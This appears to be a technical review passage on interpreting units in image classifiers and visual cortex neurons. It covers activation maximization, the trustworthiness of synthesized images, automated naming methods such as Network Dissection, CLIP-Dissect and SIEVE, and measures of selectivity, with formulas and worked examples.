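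Real neurons are also noisy. When Xiao and Kreiman simulated random spike counts, with about 20 spikes for a good image, XDream still did better than random pictures in four of five layers. It had no significant advantage in CaffeNet's output layer. Two other search algorithms had outperformed the genetic algorithm in later layers without noise, but neither did with noise.

Researchers can use gradients with neurons indirectly by running activation maximization on a network trained to predict the neurons' responses. Such a network allows unlimited trials, but its predictions may be wrong for images unlike those it was trained on. XDream avoids this error by measuring the real response to every image it tests.

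### Choosing from a fixed pool

An adaptive search can also use only real photographs. In *Adaptive stimulus selection for optimizing neural population responses* (2017), Cowley, Williamson and colleagues describe Adept, which chooses from a pool of about 10,000 natural images. It was designed for recordings of many neurons at once, so it selects images to produce both strong responses across the whole group and response patterns unlike those already recorded.

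Adept first represents every picture by an embedding x, a list of several hundred activations from a middle layer of GoogLeNet. Let r_k be the list of neural responses to picture k, and let ‖r_k‖ be its overall strength, the square root of the sum of squares. The predicted strength for an unseen picture s is a weighted average over the pictures already shown:

predicted ‖r_s‖ = Σ_k w_k · ‖r_k‖

w_k = K(x_s, x_k) / Σ_l K(x_s, x_l), where K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / h²)

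Pictures with embeddings close to x_s get the most weight, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Adept predicts the average distance from earlier response patterns in the same way, adds the two predictions, and shows the picture with the highest total.

Cowley and colleagues first tested Adept on 200 units from a middle layer of a ResNet. Adept started with five random pictures and then chose 2,000. The average response to the chosen pictures was 15.5% higher than to 2,000 random ones. In seven recording sessions with 87 to 96 neural units in area V4 of a monkey, the increase was 19.5%.

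These figures compare equal numbers of pictures, so they don't show how many fewer stimuli Adept needed. It is also hard to estimate from them how many fewer someone would need to find one neuron's preferred image. Adept never repeats a picture, so in the network test it had to use a fifth of the pool, including many mediocre pictures. It also had to choose pictures for all the units at once. A random fifth of the pool already has a 20% chance of containing any given unit's best picture.

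The prediction also depends on the embedding. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled recorded responses among the pictures, which removes any link between embedding and response, Adept performed no better than random choice.

The same formula shows why adaptive methods stall on rarely active units. If every picture so far has produced a response of zero, the weighted average is zero for every candidate, whatever the embeddings are. The predicted distances are also zero, so all the candidates tie. A genetic algorithm has the same problem, because it can't rank the codes when all 20 scores are zero.

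Suppose a unit responds to one picture in 1,000. The probability that it responds to none of the five random starting pictures is 99.5%, and for a first round of 20 it is 98%. On average, it takes 1,000 random pictures to get the first response. Adaptive search saves time only after that first response. Recording many neurons together makes the problem harder to notice, since some neuron usually responds, but the search then moves toward pictures that activate that neuron and may never reach those that would activate a silent one.

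Researchers can rank images by a network unit's pre-activation even when the unit is inactive. They can't do this with a biological neuron that doesn't fire, but they can start with pictures that cover many kinds of content.

ImageBeagle, introduced by Gondur and colleagues in 2026, does something similar. It links each of 30 million natural images to its 1,000 nearest neighbours, measured by the distance between their ResNet50 features. The search alternates between a global step, which tries images from a small set that represents the whole collection, and a local step, which moves to the neighbour with the strongest response. In tests on models of V4 neurons, the search often came close to the best of all 30 million images after trying only 10,000. Random search did much worse, because it needed exponentially more images for a linear increase in response. The V4 models predict responses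 that rise and fall around a baseline, so they give the local step more guidance than a ReLU unit that outputs zero for almost every image.

### How far synthesized images can be trusted

The goldfish unit's evolved image activated it 79% more strongly than any ImageNet picture did. The image may show the unit's feature in an unusually pure form, or it may activate the unit in a way that no photograph does, in which case it is weak evidence of how the unit responds to ordinary pictures.

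Geirhos and colleagues first showed that visualizations can misrepresent a network's normal behaviour, by building altered networks with misleading synthesized images but almost unchanged responses to photographs. They then tested whether visualizations also misrepresent an ordinary InceptionV1. They used output units because the category each one should detect is known. If the synthesized image for "cat" activates the output unit in the same way as cat photographs do, the image and the photographs should produce similar activations in earlier layers.

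They randomly chose ten categories and synthesized ten images for each. In every layer, they measured how similarly two images ranked the activations, using Spearman correlation, and placed the result on a scale set by natural images:

normalized similarity = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_syn is the average correlation between synthesized images and photographs of the same category, s_same is the average between photographs of the same category, and s_diff is the average between photographs of different categories. A value of 1 means that a synthesized cat resembles a photographed cat as closely as another cat photograph does, and 0 means that it is no closer than a photograph of an aeroplane.

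The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The low values are most worrying in the middle layers, because units there are supposed to detect things like object parts, and a good synthesized image of a cat should share those with real cats. Low values in the earliest layers are less surprising, since a synthesized image can have quite different colours and textures and still show the right object.

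Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why synthesized images fail this test. Geirhos and colleagues checked two other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which shares no categories with ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same category within these collections were still much more similar to each other than synthesized images were to ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that synthesized images may simply be much further from normal photographs than NINCO is.

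Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose someone knows a unit's most and least activating images and their activations, f_max and f_min, and wants to predict the unit's response to a new image. Always guessing the midpoint is off by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the unit, no other method using this information can guarantee a smaller error. They also prove that this information isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

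This is because many different units can share the same extremes. For example, one unit might respond with 1 to its best dog image and 0 to all cars, while another has the same best and worst images but responds with 0.99 to cars. Any single prediction for a car is wrong by at least 0.495 for one of the two units. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall. Guarantees are possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

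Defenders can reply that this standard is very demanding. The theorem concerns the worst error on any possible input, while someone naming a unit's feature needs to be right about most ordinary pictures. The theorem covers trained networks but allows any training data, and units trained on photographs may be far more predictable than the worst case. As Geirhos and colleagues note, the argument also applies to the natural pictures that activate a unit most strongly, so it is no reason to prefer those to synthesized images.

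The similarity test is harder to dismiss, although it covers only one synthesis method and the output units of one network. It also compares whole layers, including units that have little effect on the category being tested. A photograph of a cat usually includes a background, such as a sofa or a garden, that a synthesized image may lack. Some of the difference could come from this background, which matters little if the aim is to isolate the cat. Comparing only the units that contribute most to the "cat" score would help to settle this.

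The gap in response strength between synthesized and natural images also varies. In a ResNet50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, Geirhos and colleagues found that synthesized and natural images produced more similar activations, and that some units responded slightly more to a natural image. In recordings from V4 neurons, Gondur and colleagues found that natural and synthesized preferred images produced similar responses.

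Synthesis still has an advantage when two things always occur together in photographs, such as a bird and a branch, because it can produce one without the other. But it can fail to separate them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that detects grass in a network trained on pictures where every cow stands on grass. A synthesized image of a cow on grass would pass their similarity test but still suggest the wrong feature.

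They recommend using synthesized images to suggest what a unit detects, not to confirm it, and always looking at real pictures as well. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* shows both kinds of image for five V4 neurons, placing images optimized from different random starts next to the photographs with the strongest responses among 1.2 million from ImageNet. For the grass unit, the next step would be to record its responses to photographs of empty meadows and of cows indoors.

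## Naming a unit from labelled or captioned images, 2017 to 2026

By 2017, finding the images that activate a unit most strongly was routine, but a person still had to work out what those images had in common. That is slow for a network with thousands of units, and two people may describe the same unit differently. Researchers therefore began to automate the naming, first by comparing a unit's activity with labels that people had drawn on images, and later by using models that connect images with text.

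### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined several collections of labelled images into one, called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours, textures and materials to parts, objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. A pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Every concept appears in at least ten images. The average colour appears in about 59,000, the average object in 491 and the average scene in 38.

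The procedure compares each unit with every concept:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position on its map.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all these positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, using interpolation to fill in the values between the original positions.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
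5. For each concept, compare M with the set of pixels that have that label, L, by computing

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The bars denote the number of pixels, and each sum includes only images with labels of the same kind as the concept. If the concept is an object, the sums leave out images that have only texture labels, because nobody marked the objects in them. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's name, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

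Suppose there are 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels in total. The unit's mask covers about 0.5% of these pixels, or 50,000. If lamps cover 100,000 pixels and 20,000 of the mask's pixels lie on lamps, the union is 50,000 + 100,000 − 20,000 = 130,000 pixels, and the IoU is 20,000/130,000, or about 0.15. A mask placed at random would have about 500 pixels on lamps and an IoU of 0.003.

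The cut-off of 0.04 is far above chance but still lenient. In this example, about 5,800 pixels on lamps would be enough, so almost nine tenths of the mask could lie on other things. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank. This is better evidence for using the method to compare networks than for trusting the name of any one unit.

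The fixed size of the mask also rules out some correct names. If the sky covered 20% of the pixels (2 million), a unit whose whole mask lay on sky would have an IoU of only 0.025 and would not count as a sky detector.

Bau and colleagues checked the names by showing people the 15 images that most strongly activated a unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most activating regions highlighted. They asked whether a given name described most of these regions. They tested only units for which people had already found a valid description. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

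This may be partly because later layers suit the vocabulary better. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found that in the last of these layers, 114 of the 194 interpretable units detected objects, while in the first layer, 36 of the 57 detected colours. Even a reasonable match can suggest the wrong feature. For example, the procedure named one unit "crosswalk" that people had described as "horizontal lines".

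Naming single units only makes sense if they match concepts better than arbitrary combinations of units do. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the outputs of a layer's 256 units, which replaces each output with a weighted sum of all of them. The rotation loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one output fell by 80%, so individual units in that network were much easier to name than random mixtures.

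### Matching images with words

Drawing outlines around objects is expensive, and Network Dissection can only use names in its labelled collection. A 2020 version replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that assigns each pixel to a category. This removed the need to label the probe images, but the method could still only use names the segmentation model had learned.

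*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for pixel labels. It uses CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers, so that an image and a fitting description get similar lists. The method needs a set of probe images and a separate list of possible names, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. The method then records the unit's average activation for each image and picks the word whose scores best match those activations.

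A simple measure of similarity between the two lists worked poorly, probably because it gave too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. For a unit that is mostly inactive, that is nearly all of them. Oikarinen and Weng got the best results with

score(t) = log Π_x [1 + b(x) · (p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

Here b(x) is the probability, from 0 to 1, that image x is among the unit's most activating images, and p(t|x) is the probability of word t given that image. If b(x) is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the image has no effect. If b(x) is 1, the bracket equals p(t|x), so a word that doesn't fit the image lowers the product. The last term favours words that fit fewer images.

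The method named all units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on output units, whose correct names are known. Using the same images and concepts as Network Dissection, it named 58% of a scene classifier's 267 output units exactly right, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Hidden units have no known correct names. Oikarinen and Weng also checked 500 randomly chosen units and found the descriptions a good match for 65.5% of them on average.

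CLIP-Dissect discards information about where in the image a unit is active. CLIP scores whole images, so if a unit responds to branches and most of the images that activate it show birds on branches, "bird" may fit as well as "branch". Oikarinen and Weng also note that the method sometimes gives a higher-level name than the unit warrants.

### Captions and experiments

Some features don't have a one-word name. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives the example of a unit that responds to grass near animals, but not to grass without animals nearby. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short description instead of choosing a word from a list. It takes a unit's 15 strongest images, masks out the regions where the unit is not strongly active, and looks for the description d that maximizes

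log p(d|E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

where E is the set of masked images, p(d|E) is the probability that a person would describe them with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.04 for these images and 0.02 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.03 and 0.0001. The first description is more probable for the images, but its score is −2.44, compared with −1.66 for the second. The second term therefore favours specific descriptions over generic ones.

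Both probabilities come from models trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit. For an AlexNet left out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.38 on a measure of textual similarity to the human descriptions, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection. MILAN did worse on unfamiliar subjects. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it missed the cupcakes for a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

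More general models have since made this special training unnecessary. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which combines existing image and language models and needs neither labelled data nor a fixed list of concepts. They report that its descriptions were chosen as the best for a unit more than twice as often as those of the best earlier method.

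A caption can only describe what the selected images have in common, including anything that appears in all of them by chance. MAIA, introduced in 2024, can test which of these shared features the unit responds to. It is an agent, a model that chooses its own actions, in this case by writing and running short programs. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives the instructions for a compact version. The agent can retrieve the images that activate a unit most strongly, generate images from text, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response to each. If the strongest images all show a bird on a branch, it could generate a branch without a bird, or edit a photograph so that the bird sits on a wire. It then revises its guess and plans another experiment. The instructions recommend one to three images or edits per experiment, and the agent must give its conclusion after 25 rounds.

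*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA and lets the agent reuse results from earlier experiments and choose how to display them. Such an agent depends heavily on the model that runs it. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), MAIA running on GPT-4o gave no description on the first attempt for about 10 units of a ResNet-50 and about 20 of a vision transformer. Some other models failed to write working code or lost track of the images when the instructions were long.

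### Testing a name on generated images

SIEVE, which Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, makes such a test part of a fixed procedure. It first excludes units without a clear preference. For each unit in a network's second-to-last layer, it divides the 99th percentile of the activations over the probe set by the median, and keeps the unit if the ratio is above 10. A unit with a 99th percentile of 2 and a median of 0.1 has a ratio of 20, so it passes. If its median were 0.5, the ratio would be 4 and the unit would fail.

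The ratio is infinite or undefined if a unit outputs exactly zero on more than half of the images, because the median is then zero. If the unit is active on less than 1% of images, the 99th percentile is also zero and the ratio is 0/0. Ji and colleagues don't discuss these cases. Exact zeros are less common in the layer they study, because its activations are often averages over a whole map, but very sparse units would still need a separate rule.

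For each unit that passes, SIEVE takes the 20 images that activate it most strongly and crops them to the most active region. It then groups the crops by appearance, choosing the number of groups that makes them most compact and clearly separated, and uses CLIP to find two candidate names for each group. A unit that responds to two different things can therefore get a name for each, provided both appear in the top 20 images.

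An image generator then produces new images from each name. SIEVE measures the activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one unit in a ResNet-18, both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seemed to fit the images that activated it most strongly. The activation rate was 26% for the first name and 98% for the second, so the first was probably wrong.

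For a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86% for SIEVE and 58% for CLIP-Dissect. This comparison favours SIEVE because SIEVE discards names with a below-average rate and then recomputes the average. For example, if four names have rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, discarding the last two raises the average from 60% to 85% without improving any name. Without this step, SIEVE's average was 73%, which is still well above 58%, but excluding units with a low ratio may account for part of the difference.

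In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for modelled macaque V1 and V4 neurons, again with 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They selected the 15 most activating images for each neuron. If the neuron was active enough at rest for its firing to fall noticeably, they also selected the 15 least activating images.

Lad and colleagues used a vision-language model to write a detailed caption for each image, then a language model to summarize what the captions in each set had in common. They compared captions rather than images because current models have trouble comparing many images at once. An image generator then turned each summary into new images. The summaries often got the position, size or angle of a feature wrong, so the researchers also shifted, scaled and rotated these images to find the version with the strongest or weakest predicted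 response.

For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the best generated image produced a higher predicted response than 95% of the photographs. Random photographs given the same adjustments met this threshold for only 8.8% of neurons. Descriptions of the least activating images worked about as well in V4, where the best image fell into the lowest 5% of responses for 97.6% of neurons, compared with 13.3% for random photographs. In V1, descriptions of what activates a neuron were just as successful, but descriptions of what suppresses it succeeded for only 56.6% of neurons, compared with 23.5% for random photographs. Lad and colleagues suggest that words may not describe precise angles and fine patterns well enough.

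These results show that the descriptions contain real information about the modelled neurons, but the test is easier to pass than the percentages suggest. It counts only the best generated image for each neuron, while SIEVE's activation rate counts all the images. A generated image can also pass with a response well below those to the original 15 images, because the top 5% of 1.2 million photographs includes 60,000 of them. And because the neurons are models, an error in a model could produce a description that fits the model but not the living cell.

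### How the choice of images changes the name

All of these methods begin with a probe set, and the name can depend heavily on which images are in it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection twice to the same ResNet-18, a scene classifier. They first used the images from ADE20k, a part of Broden with many complete scenes, and then those from Pascal, another part of Broden. With both sets, 123 units passed the cut-off of 0.04. According to the list of units in the appendix, 69 of them got very different names (the main text says 60). Here are four of the 69:

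| Unit | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal | IoU of the Pascal name on ADE20k | IoU of the ADE20k name on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 172 | car (0.055) | bus (0.101) | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 383 | bed (0.069) | curtain (0.079) | 0.064 | 0.010 |

A unit that responds to two unrelated things could get a different name from each set, and both names would be correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this by looking up each name's score on the other set. Only seven of the 69 units, including unit 383, responded strongly to both concepts. They conclude that such units don't explain most of the differences in names.

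The disagreement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks from these numbers. Some of the 69 pairs are closely related, such as "car" and "bus" or "sea" and "boat". Some scores may also be zero only because the two sets use different words. Nine of these units are called "bus" with Pascal but have an IoU of 0.000 for "bus" on ADE20k. ADE20k also has the label "autobus", and two other units got "autobus" from ADE20k and "bus" from Pascal. The difference in labels doesn't explain the mismatch for unit 257, though, because its name on ADE20k would have been "autobus" instead of "tent" if its IoU for "autobus" had been above 0.042.

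The contents of Pascal and ADE20k differ a lot. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show the whole room. A concept can also stand in for a feature that has no label. For example, if a unit responded to large, smooth, box-like shapes, the closest label might be "tent" in one set and "bus" in the other.

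Removing the need for labels doesn't solve this problem. When Oikarinen and Weng named the output units of a ResNet-50 from the same list of 20,000 words, the average similarity between the proposed and correct names was 0.53 with images from ImageNet, on which the network had been trained, and 0.37 with CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 categories.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe set that resembles the training images, and suggest a way to compare probe sets. They retrained only the scene classifier's last layer to reproduce the classifier's original predictions, using images from one probe set at a time. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. By this measure, ADE20k is closer to the training images, but neither set covers everything the classifier uses.

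### Why rarely active units are more exposed

A unit that responds to a common colour or to vertical edges will find plenty of examples in almost any collection. For a rarely active unit, the choice of collection can decide whether there are any examples at all. Pascal has about 1,200 images with dogs, and ADE20k has about 100. If a unit responds only to one breed, and one dog in a hundred belongs to it, Pascal would have about 12 suitable images and ADE20k about one. With ADE20k, the other 14 of the unit's 15 strongest images would show something else, and a caption of what they have in common would probably not mention dogs. (How the size of the probe set affects this is a separate question, which comes later.)

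Another difficulty for Network Dissection is that if a ReLU unit is active at fewer than 0.5% of positions, no threshold above zero gives a mask of the required size. The threshold falls to zero, and a rule that marks every pixel at or above it would mark every pixel in every image. Marking only pixels above zero avoids this, but the mask is then smaller than for other units, which makes the scores harder to compare.

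A relative threshold can also hide that a feature is missing. Network Dissection always keeps the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, even if the strongest of them are weak. The mask then shows what the unit responds to weakly, and the mask's overlap with some concept may still exceed 0.04.

CLIP-Dissect may do better when the unit responds at least weakly to related images. Oikarinen and Weng report that it can detect concepts that don't appear in the probe images. The method can't help with a unit that outputs zero for the whole set, because there is no pattern of activations to match with words.

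### What a test on new images can repair

New images are most useful for rejecting a name that fits the strongest probe images by coincidence, as "small round beards" did. An agent such as MAIA can also separate things that usually occur together by adding or removing one of them. Generated images can show combinations that the probe set lacks.

However, a high activation rate doesn't show that a name is specific enough. If a unit responds to any dog, images of a "curly dense coat" will activate it as long as the generator puts the coat on a dog. The test would also need images of dogs with short, smooth coats and of other animals with curly coats. A name can also pass the test if it fits only the unit's strongest responses.

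The test also depends on what the generator can produce. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a scene classifier, and the generated images looked quite different from the real ones. Lad and colleagues caution that features common in ImageNet may be the ones that every stage of their method handles well, because the photographs came from ImageNet and the models that wrote the captions, generated the new images and predicted the responses were all trained on similar material. This can't explain the whole result, since the random photographs went through the same models and did much worse, but it is still unclear whether the descriptions hold for other kinds of image.

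Most importantly, a test can only support or reject names that someone has already proposed. Suppose a unit detects church organs, which activate it at 10, but the probe set contains no images of them. Its strongest responses there are to radiators, at about 0.3, and its top 1% of activations begins at 0.2. SIEVE would propose "radiator" and generate new images of radiators. Nearly all of them would activate the unit above 0.2, so the name would pass with an activation rate close to 100%.

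Comparing these activations with the unit's response to a synthesized image could reveal the problem. Synthesized images usually activate a unit more strongly than photographs do, so a moderate gap is weak evidence. But if a synthesized image activated the organ unit 30 times as strongly as any radiator did, the probe set would very likely lack images of what the unit detects.

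## Whether the strongest images represent the whole unit, 2018 to 2026

Most search and naming methods use only the images that activate a unit most strongly. A unit that is active on 11% of a million image crops responds to 110,000 of them, and the top 20 are fewer than one in 5,000 of those. The rest may show weaker versions of the same thing or something different.

### A curve detector across its whole range

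Unit 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 is one of the most closely studied units in any image classifier. The images that activate it most strongly contain curves of one orientation. Many of them show clocks, so someone who saw only the strongest images might call it a clock detector.

The unit's pre-activation averages about −200 and is above zero in 11% of cases. Above zero, the distribution has an exponential tail, so each equal increase in activation reduces the number of cases by the same factor. If active cases averaged 100, for example, about 37% of them would exceed 100, 5% would exceed 300 and 0.7% would exceed 500.

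In 2020, researchers studying this unit looked at random images from every part of its activation distribution. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and the weak positive ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Pre-activations near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative ones came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. A curve of the wrong orientation therefore pushes the unit further below its threshold than no curve at all, but the ReLU output doesn't show this difference because it is zero in both cases.

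They also checked which part of each image caused the response. The pre-activation is a weighted sum, so each activation in the previous layer contributes to it separately. For the strongest images, these contributions indicated that the response came from the curves rather than from something else that clocks have in common.

One of the researchers then drew the same number of images from each activation range of width 100, more than 800 in all, and labelled them by hand without seeing their activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation, and unrelated images. The labels matched the activations well, and almost all of the strongest activations came from curves. But he noticed no curve in many of the images that activated the unit weakly. The contributions from the previous layer suggested that many of these contained subtle curves. This is plausible,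 but the evidence comes from the same network that is being tested.

### Weighting responses by their strength

Drawing equal numbers of images from each activation range hides how rare strong activations are. If we again assume that active cases average 100, about 740 in a million crops would have an activation above 500. If 90% of these show curves, that is about 670 curves. If the labeller also sees a curve in 1% of the 890,000 crops that leave the unit inactive, that adds 8,900. Most curves would then seem to leave the unit inactive, even if all 8,900 labels were mistakes. The researchers did not report recall, the share of all curves that activate the unit, because such labelling errors could dominate it.

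They asked instead how much each range of activations contributes to the unit's average output. If p(a) is the probability density of activation a, the average is

E[a] = ∫ a · p(a) da

Inactive cases add nothing to this integral, and one case with an activation of 300 adds as much as three with an activation of 100. The contribution of activations near a is therefore a · p(a). If c(a) is the share of images at that level that show curves, the contribution of curves to the average is

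share = ∫ a · p(a) · c(a) da / ∫ a · p(a) da

For an exponential tail with mean τ, the cases above a level t make up e^(−t/τ) of the active cases but (1 + t/τ) · e^(−t/τ) of the total activation. Here is an example with τ = 100 and invented shares of curves:

| Activation | Share of active cases | Share of total activation | Curves at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 63% | 26% | 20% |
| 100–200 | 23% | 33% | 45% |
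| 200–300 | 9% | 21% | 80% |
| Above 300 | 5% | 20% | 95% |

In this example, active curves make up 35% of active cases and less than 4% of all cases, but they contribute 56% of the total activation. For the real unit, curves and imperfect curves together contributed 55%. The researchers think the rest comes from labelling errors and noisy images that wrongly activate the unit.

The measure weights each activation in proportion to its size. This matches the weighted sum in the next layer, where an activation of 300 has three times the effect of an activation of 100. But a later threshold can cancel a small contribution, and max pooling passes on only the highest value in a neighbourhood. In both cases the measure understates the importance of strong activations. It also gives no weight to inactivity, which can be informative because it is evidence that there is no such curve.

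Drawings gave the researchers more control than photographs. Some simple drawn curves activated units of this kind up to 24 standard deviations above their average, and colour made little difference. The units also responded weakly to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, and responded more to an angle as its corner became rounder. But tiny changes in a drawing sometimes changed the response dramatically. Together with the labels, these tests are strong evidence that unit 379 mainly detects curves, though it is less clear that every weak response fits that description.

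### Measures of selectivity that disagree

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) reached a much more sceptical conclusion about other units. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, they compared several measures of selectivity on 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures the network classified correctly.

One measure is precision, here the largest share of a unit's 60 strongest pictures that belong to a single ImageNet category. Another is class selectivity. If m_A is the unit's average activation for category A and m_other is its average for all other pictures, this is

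(m_A − m_other) / (m_A + m_other)

Both can be high for a unit that misses most of the category. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pictures show lighthouses. A unit has an activation of 90 on 60 of them, 20 on another 240, and 0 on the remaining 700. It also has an activation of 20 on 1,980 (2%) of the 99,000 pictures without lighthouses.

The 60 strongest pictures all show lighthouses, so the precision is 100%. The average activation is 10.2 for lighthouses and 0.4 for everything else, which gives a class selectivity of 9.8/10.6, or 0.92. But with a threshold just above 20, the unit detects only 6% of the lighthouses. With a threshold of zero it detects 30%, but only 300 of the 2,280 pictures that activate it, or 13%, show lighthouses.

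Sparsity alone can produce a high class selectivity, because m_other is close to zero for a unit that rarely responds. A unit that responds to only one picture in the collection has the maximum score of 1. In AlexNet's layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

Gale and colleagues' main example is unit 1199 in layer fc6. Of its 60 strongest pictures, 59 show Monarch butterflies, and its class selectivity is 0.92. They point out that these 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch pictures. This is weak evidence, because even a perfect Monarch detector could have at most 60 of them in its top 60.

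The unit outputs zero for about 83% of all pictures, including 72 Monarchs, and its responses to other Monarchs cover the whole range up to the maximum. Gale and colleagues also measured, for each unit, what share of a category's pictures activate it more strongly than every picture from any other category. The highest share for any unit was 8%. This test is strict, since one picture of a similar butterfly could lower the score sharply, but they saw a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the pictures above the threshold to come from other categories.

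Another of their measures, informedness, looks for the best threshold instead of the top of the list:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Informedness is recall (the share of the category above the threshold) plus specificity (the share of all other pictures below it) minus 1. Unit 1199 has a high informedness of 0.82, yet Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the pictures above its best threshold are not Monarchs. They call this a false-alarm rate, but they define that term as the share of non-Monarchs above the threshold, which can't exceed 18% if informedness is 0.82.

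The two figures differ so much because Monarchs are rare. If 10% of the other pictures exceeded the threshold, that would be 72,000 pictures, or 58 times the number of Monarchs. The unit can therefore separate typical Monarchs from typical other pictures well, even though most of the pictures that activate it show something else.

Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. They would call a unit a detector if, at some threshold, it responded to most pictures of a category and to fewer pictures of other things. They found the same lack of selectivity in three units from GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had rated as the best bus detectors in their networks. None of the three reached a precision of 75%.

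The argument against calling unit 1199 a Monarch detector is convincing, but it doesn't show that the unit detects nothing in particular. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarch pictures than in others. If that feature were a pattern of orange and black, for example, the unit would correctly ignore a Monarch with folded wings in poor light and respond to a similar pattern on something else. Low recall can mean that the test used the wrong concept. Unit 379 would also fail a test based on ImageNet categories, because "curve" isn't one of them.

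### What the weaker activations do

A different objection is that the strongest examples are unusually easy to interpret. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the labelled images of Broden to compare single channels with weighted combinations of all the channels in a layer. For "dog", they took the channel whose mask best matched the labelled dogs and measured its overlap with the dog in each picture separately, which shows differences that a single IoU for the whole collection hides. In many pictures there was no overlap at all, often because no activation exceeded the threshold for the top 0.5%.

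Net2Vec suggests ranking the pictures in which the mask overlaps the labelled concept by intersection over union (IoU), dividing them into ten equal groups, and showing one picture from each. Masks for "dog" and "airplane" from a single channel made sense only in the higher groups, while those from a combination of channels were informative for most of the pictures, even near the bottom of the ranking. Combinations matched or beat the best single channel for 76–92% of labelled concepts, depending on the layer.

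This shows that one channel usually represents a concept poorly, but some of the misses come from the method. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has a 13×13 map, so keeping only the top 0.5% of activations leaves less than one position per picture on average. A lower threshold might have found more of the dogs, but also more false matches.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much the weaker activations affect the network's output. They set one channel of ResNet-50 to zero at a time and ran the ImageNet validation images through the network. For each image x, they computed

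I(x) = [ΔAcc(x) − ΔLoss(x)] / 2

where ΔAcc(x) and ΔLoss(x) compare the intact network with the altered one, as fractions of the intact network's total accuracy and total loss. I(x) is positive if the channel helps with that image. They ranked the images by the channel's average activation and added up the absolute values of I(x), starting with the strongest.

For comparison with their results, the last column below gives the share that the strongest images would have if every image mattered in proportion to its activation and the activations were exponentially distributed. For the top fraction β of images, this calculated share is β · (1 + ln(1/β)).

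| Strongest images included | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last group of layers | Calculated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.27% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% | 33.0% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% | 84.7% |

The 15 images that MILAN uses to describe a unit account for about 0.25% of the channel's effect, even though each matters almost nine times as much as an average image. The strongest tenth of images accounts for 39% of the effect in later layers, compared with 12% in the first layer.

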